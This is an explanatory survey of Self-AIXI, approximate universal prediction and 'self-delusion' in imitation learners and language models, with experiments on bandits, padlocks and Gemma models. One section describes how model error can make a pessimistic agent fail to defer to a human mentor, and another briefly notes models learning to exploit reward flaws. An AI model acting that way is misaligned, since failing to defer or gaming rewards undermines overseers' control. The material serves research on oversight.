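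The researchers trained all the networks on sequences of 256 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers failed to generalise to the longer sequences, while LSTMs did better. Context tree weighting avoids this problem because it applies the same exact rule at any length. This matters for an agent because its history keeps growing for as long as it runs.

### Predicting its own actions instead of searching

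An agent with a trained predictor still has to plan. AIXI values an action by assuming it will choose optimally at every later step, so it has to search. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Veness and others proposed in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), instead assumes it will keep behaving as it usually does. It keeps one Bayesian mixture over environments and another over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), it reweights the policies by how well each predicts the agent's own actions. It treats those actions as evidence about its habits, not about its environment. For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the return from taking it now and then following its usual habits, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

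Self-prediction can replace search because the agent's habits improve. When the agent finds an action better than its usual one, it takes that action, and its model of itself gradually learns the change. Its later estimates are then based on the better habit. In Extended Tiger, where the agent must stand up before opening a door, one-step rollouts failed because they used random moves after standing. A self-predicting agent that had learned to open the right door would correctly estimate the value of standing up without looking any further ahead.

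The same puzzle suggests how the method could get stuck. An agent that has never stood up may expect to open a door at random once it does, for an average reward of −35 (the gold is worth 30 in this version). So it stays in its chair and never gets the evidence that would correct this expectation.

Self-AIXI's inventors offered a proof that it becomes optimal in the long run. Kim and Lee say the proof rests on unjustified assumptions, a criticism they credit to Cole Wyeth in 2025. One of these assumptions, "off-policy sensibility", concerns courses of action that the agent would not itself choose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* then gave a counterexample showing that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. For any fixed number of steps of lookahead, there are a computable environment and a universal machine for which an agent that plans that far, then relies on its self-model,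 never converges to the best long-term plan. Because the machine is chosen to make the agent fail, the result rules out a general guarantee but does not show that failure is common.

Kim and Lee repaired the result in 2026 by making the agent act at random with a small fixed probability. Every short sequence of actions then has some chance of occurring, which makes the agent's estimates accurate even for actions it would not normally take. They prove that the agent's expected return eventually stays within a small margin of the best it could still achieve from its current position. The margin depends on how often it acts at random. An agent that has already made an irreversible mistake can therefore satisfy the guarantee. Reaching the margin could also take a very long time, because some sequences are rarely tried. With four actions and random choices 4% of the time, a particular sequence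 of five actions that the agent doesn't favour has a one in ten billion chance of occurring at any given moment.

The repaired proof also requires the agent's mixture over policies to include the agent's own policy, which depends on that mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to resolve this circularity and build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The agent is still only limit-computable.

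In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind stored the results of chess search in a network. They trained a transformer on evaluations by Stockfish, an engine that searches, and the transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games without looking ahead.

### How a small average error can hide a large one

A trained network only approximates the ideal mixture, and its error can be concentrated in particular environments even when its average loss is low. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a network whose total log loss over a whole sequence exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits on average, with environments weighted by their prior. Under the same weighting, its total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η on average, but in a single environment of prior weight *w* the excess can be of order η/*w*.

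Suppose a deterministic environment has a prior weight of one in a million and begins with a string that no other environment produces. A network matches the ideal mixture except after that string, where it treats the next 10,000 binary symbols as coin flips. Each of those predictions adds at most one bit of loss relative to the mixture, but only one training sequence in a million begins with that string, so η is at most 0.01 bits. In the rare environment, each of the 10,000 predictions has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 5,000, whereas the ideal mixture's total would be below 14. Under Solomonoff's weights, each extra bit in an environment's shortest description doubles the possible penalty.

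This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show that real networks concentrate their errors in this way. Li and Teng suggest that the theorem helps explain why models with strong average benchmark results can do badly on rare tasks. They propose giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If that share rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and η stays at 0.01 bits, the η/*w* term falls from 10,000 to 1.

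### Planning with an approximate model

The data determines which of a passive predictor's errors matter, whereas an agent that plans determines this through the actions it chooses. It tends to choose badly, because it is more likely to take a branch when an error makes that branch look better than it is. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's analysis to agents that plan.

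In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent makes a series of two-way choices and then either succeeds or fails. One series succeeds a quarter of the time, but the model predicts three quarters. Every other series succeeds half the time. With 20 choices made at random during training, the misjudged series comes up about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. But the planner picks that series every time, which halves its chance of success. If the training behaviour never includes an action, the model can be badly wrong about that action and still have zero average error.

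The two kinds of rarity can multiply. If an environment has a weight of one in a thousand, and the training behaviour enters a branch one time in a thousand, the penalty for an agent that always enters that branch can be of order a million times η. This happens only if the agent's earlier percepts have revealed which environment it is in. If all environments look alike until the prediction is made, only the rarity of the branch counts. More training on the rare task does not make up for missing behaviour, because the agent's data must also include the actions its planner might choose.

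These errors can also change whether an agent defers to a human. Golden Handcuffs, which Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen proposed in 2026, is a Bayesian agent designed to be pessimistic. It allows for an outcome as bad as −*L* on a scale where the best is 1, and it hands control to a mentor when the best return it can expect falls below a threshold. Suwandi shows that an approximate agent is guaranteed to make the same decision as the ideal one only if the ideal agent's expected return is far enough from that threshold. The margin needed is (*L* + 1) times the largest possible error in the model's probabilities, plus any error from imperfect planning.

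For example, if *L* is 9 and the probabilities can be off by 0.02, the expected return can be off by 0.2. With a threshold of 0, an ideal agent that expected −0.1 would defer, while an approximate one might calculate +0.1 and carry on. Raising the threshold by 0.2 makes the approximate agent defer whenever the ideal one would, though it will sometimes defer unnecessarily. But the probabilities can be much less accurate after an unusual history, which is often when a mentor would be most useful. If a situation arises once in 1,000 training episodes, the log-loss error from that point on can be 1,000 times η.

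An approximate agent that defers exactly when the ideal agent does isn't guaranteed to be safe either. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, and the first action succeeds only in the first task and the second only in the second. The ideal agent breaks the tie in favour of the first action, but a tiny error leads the approximate agent to prefer the second. Both expect at least an even chance of success, so neither defers, and in the first task the ideal agent succeeds while the approximate one fails. Suwandi doesn't present this as a flaw in Golden Handcuffs under its own assumptions, but a working version would need a separate guarantee about what the agent does when it doesn't defer.

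## Keeping an agent from treating its own actions as evidence

An agent can also imitate an expert instead of planning. A builder records the expert at work, trains a sequence model to predict the whole record, including the actions, and then has the model carry out whatever it predicts the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report with Veness as sixth author, explains why this can fail even if the model predicts the expert perfectly. The agent treats an action it chose itself as evidence about hidden facts of its task, a fault the report calls self-delusion. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun first described the problem in 2010.

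### The two-box puzzle

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. As a passive predictor, the model does as well as possible. It gives each box a 1/2 probability of being opened, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

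Now the model acts in the expert's place. It has no information favoring either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Its history matches that of an expert who opened box 1, so it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still 1/2. It would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2.

The expert's choice was evidence because the prize's location had caused it. The location had no influence on the model's random pick. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to keep treating observations as evidence but to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, written do(*a*). If θ is the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the observation that follows, the two ways of updating are

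$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second formula leaves out *P*(*a* | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen *a* if θ were true. It keeps the action in the last factor because the agent has to know which box it opened to learn from the contents. Before looking, the agent gives each location a probability of 1/2. If it then finds a frog in box 1, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2.

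The second formula assumes that the hidden fact came before the action. Suppose someone waits for the choice and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The recordings would look the same, but certainty would now be justified. The builder can't tell which case applies using the probabilities alone, and so has to know what causes what.

Conventional reinforcement learning avoids self-delusion by treating an action as an input to the environment, not as something to explain. MC-AIXI does the same, since it never learns from action bits.

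### An arm that gains from every failure

Ortega and colleagues also tested a five-armed bandit, a standard problem that resembles a row of five slot machines. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time, and each of the others does so 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best.

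Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 and gets nothing. If it conditions on the pull, treating it as evidence, it multiplies the prior probability that arm 1 is best by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the prior for each other arm by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factors are just 0.25 and 0.75.

| | Arm 1 is best | Each other arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 1/5 | 1/5 |
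| After an unpaid pull, conditioning | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| After an unpaid pull, intervening | 1/13 | 3/13 |

An imitator that conditions on its own actions comes to favour the arm that has just failed. Each further failure doubles the odds of that arm against any other, so ten in a row would multiply them by 1,024. A payment multiplies them by 18. The imitator therefore becomes more confident in an arm each time it pulls it, whether or not the arm pays.

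The report prints three sample runs of 20 rounds for each method, with arm 1 always the best. With conditioning, the imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of those, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although the whole run produced only five payments. With intervening, it settled on arm 1 in all three runs, pulling it eight or nine times in the last ten rounds. Some of this was luck, because the expert pulls the best arm only six times in ten on average, and an imitator that knew the best arm would do the same. The runs illustrate the calculation but are too few for a statistical test.

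The intervening imitator uses Thompson sampling. It draws a guess about the hidden fact from its current probabilities, acts as the expert would if the guess were true, and updates only on the result. Ortega and colleagues say its behaviour converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

They find the same fault in systems that use a model to predict which actions would accompany a high score. If the recordings include both easy and hard games, most of the high scores probably came from easy ones. Asking for a high score then has the same effect as telling the model that the game is easy.

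### Why recordings are not enough

A neural network has no separate factor for *P*(*a* | θ) that a programmer could delete, so it has to learn the right predictions in training. For this, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching", in which an expert knows the hidden fact and the agent doesn't. At each step the agent predicts the expert's action, then samples an action of its own and carries it out. The expert reveals what it would have done in the agent's place, and the agent's log loss depends on the probability it gave that action. The agent's own action goes into the history, and the environment responds to it.

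In the two-box puzzle, this agent opens the wrong box and finds a frog in half of its training episodes, so minimising log loss moves its predicted probability of a prize to 1/2. DAgger, an older method, also has an expert correct a learner as it acts, but it does so to prepare the learner for situations the expert never gets into. When the expert has information hidden from the learner, the corrections remain necessary no matter how large the model and its dataset are.

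Recorded demonstrations can't supply these corrections. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the agent picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what the agent would have found. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 that time. More recordings would have the same gap. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021 and said the builder must add assumptions about what the expert might have known.

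The problem disappears when the agent can see everything that influenced the expert. If each box is labelled, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, because the action adds no information beyond the label. The problem is also small when the observations soon reveal the task, which Ortega and colleagues expect in many practical domains. It seems more serious for text, because writers rely on knowledge, intentions and sources that never appear on the page.

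For a language model, the words it generates are actions and the user's words are observations, but an ordinary model handles both in the same way. The report by Ortega and colleagues opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that goes back to offering cheeseburgers each time a customer corrects it to tacos. They also warn that if generated text ends up in a later training set, a model that learns from it as if people had written it will only reinforce its delusions.

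### Universal predictors of whole histories

A stronger predictor would not necessarily solve this. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter examined a joint predictor that applies Solomonoff induction to actions and percepts as a single sequence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that they used it to show what can go wrong, rather than proposing it as a good design.

In AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts. In the joint version, it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, so an action can change what the agent expects from its environment. AIXI's log loss stays within a fixed number of bits of the true environment's, whatever the agent does, but the joint predictor's log loss can grow without bound in the world where each percept copies the preceding action.

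This is a worst case, because the proof relies on an adversary to choose the actions. The failure also differs from the one in the two-box puzzle because the copying world contains no hidden fact, although in both cases the agent's actions change the weights of its hypotheses. Rescaling the probabilities solves the problem in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it probably won't in noisy ones, but the question is open.

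They also describe a mixture that weights each joint hypothesis only by how well it predicted the percepts. This applies the do(*a*) rule to every hypothesis and restores AIXI's guarantee. A simpler option is to assume from the start that the agent's policy and its environment are independent, as Self-AIXI does. The percept predictions are then essentially the same as AIXI's. But this assumption fails for an informed expert, whose actions depend on hidden facts about the environment.

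Suwandi applies the lesson to models trained on whole transcripts. Suwandi's guarantees for planning agents require that a model has learned how the environment responds to actions, which predicting a transcript well does not establish. They also assume that the recorded behaviour did not depend on information missing from the record.

### What alignment researchers took from the report

Leo Gao makes a closely related argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations. A person who knows a fact doesn't need to ask about it, so a model that imitates this person won't ask either, even if it lacks the fact. It will in effect guess, then act as confidently as if it had observed the answer. Gao considers this dangerous mainly because, if developers forget to supply something the demonstrator knew,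 the model carries on without any sign that something is missing. Gao expects the problem to persist in superhuman models, because imitation never rewards a model for matching its confidence to its knowledge.

Gao lists the DeepMind report only as "also relevant" and does not derive this from it. The report's remedy would not fully address the concern, because an imitator that treats its actions as interventions still guesses before it acts. It can recover from a bad guess because it does not take its own action as confirmation that the guess was right. But Gao wants the model to ask first, which matters most when the first mistake would do serious harm.

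Gao suggests adding reinforcement learning, because overconfidence reduces a model's reward. But the model may also learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Developers often limit this by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original version, but the standard penalty treats a correction in confidence like any other change. Gao would like a penalty that penalizes such corrections much less than other changes.

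In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) build directly on the report. They argue that retraining a model on its own actions removes self-delusion without needing an expert. Their test uses a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the other five vary. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so the lock always opens once they have finished. A small transformer trained on their games therefore predicts that its own attempts will open the lock too.

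The researchers then trained the model further on games it had played itself, labelled with the real results. It became much better at predicting failure, and the divergence between its predicted probabilities of the lock being open and the true ones fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate at finding the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

This result is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' warning about generated text, because the padlock games included real outcomes. A model that opens boxes at random and trains on what it finds will see a frog half the time. If it trains instead on its own unchecked reports of finding prizes, nothing in the data will correct its errors.

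Douglas and colleagues describe a second fault, which concerns the agent's future actions. In their example, players choose a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among random players, two thirds of the winners start with a heart. A model that imitates winners will therefore usually start with a heart, even though it would reliably follow a first diamond with two more and win. Each time the model is retrained on its own wins, its odds of starting with a diamond double, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to optimal play if every action initially has a nonzero probability.

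They also suggest that developers could deliberately leave both faults in place to limit what a powerful model can do as an agent. This seems a weak safeguard because, by their own results, further training would remove it, and a model that wrongly expects its actions to succeed creates other risks.

### Evidence from language models

Self-delusion occurs when a model treats its own output as evidence, whereas hallucination is the usual term for a language model's false statements. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". If the name is wrong, that is a hallucination. Self-delusion begins when the model assigns a higher probability to Maxwell being the author because that name appears in its own answer. The increase is unjustified even if the guess is correct. A test for self-delusion therefore has to change what the model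 is shown of its own past output, rather than only count false statements.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the five-armed bandit, reported in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories of a ten-armed bandit in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, though it explored too little and stuck to the best arm it had already tried. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own reasoning cut its rate from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high after many repetitions. The pattern fits self-delusion, but simply copying from the history would produce it too.

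A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, looking up one number per turn in a list they could see throughout. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was correct.

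Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations but do not distinguish between them. The training may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the history left out their earlier reasoning. Removing earlier turns also helped models without this training, which favours the second explanation. But prompting those models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which favours the first. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), counting up by one each turn still worked where keeping the running total failed.

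The running total isn't strictly a case of self-delusion, because the models had access to all the information they needed. At most, they might have treated the mistakes as evidence that whoever wrote the answers was careless.

A study from Google DeepMind comes closer, because the fact is hidden from the model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again, sometimes with advice attributed to a second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer and 13.1% of the time when they showed it. It never changed its answer when it could see the first one and received no advice. The first answer contained no new information about the city, yet seeing it raised the model's confidence. Either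 self-delusion or a learned preference for consistency would have this effect. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, showed the same bias.

Reinforcement learning therefore reduces these effects in some models and tasks but does not reliably remove them. The padlock result depended on showing the model the real consequences of its own mistakes. Training that rarely shows the consequences of one kind of mistake does little to teach a model not to treat that kind of mistake as evidence.

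Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that reasoning models still rely too much on their past replies in ordinary conversations. They tested three open reasoning models and GPT-5.2, and replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often led to answers at least as good as those the models gave with the full replies. In one conversation, a model wrote code for one method, then introduced a bug by reusing a setting from that code when the user asked for a different method. A model can rely too much on old text in this way without inferring anything about a hidden fact.

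Deleting past replies is a cruder remedy than treating them as interventions. The do(*a*) rule discards what an action implies about its causes but keeps the action itself, so the agent can still predict its effects. Deletion removes the action too, and a model can't fix the second function in its program if it can no longer see the program. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) shows, in a test of GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks, that deleting replies helped less the more the user's next message depended on them. Its proposed method first checks whether earlier replies are misleading the model. If they are, one version discards them and reconstructs the task from the user's messages.
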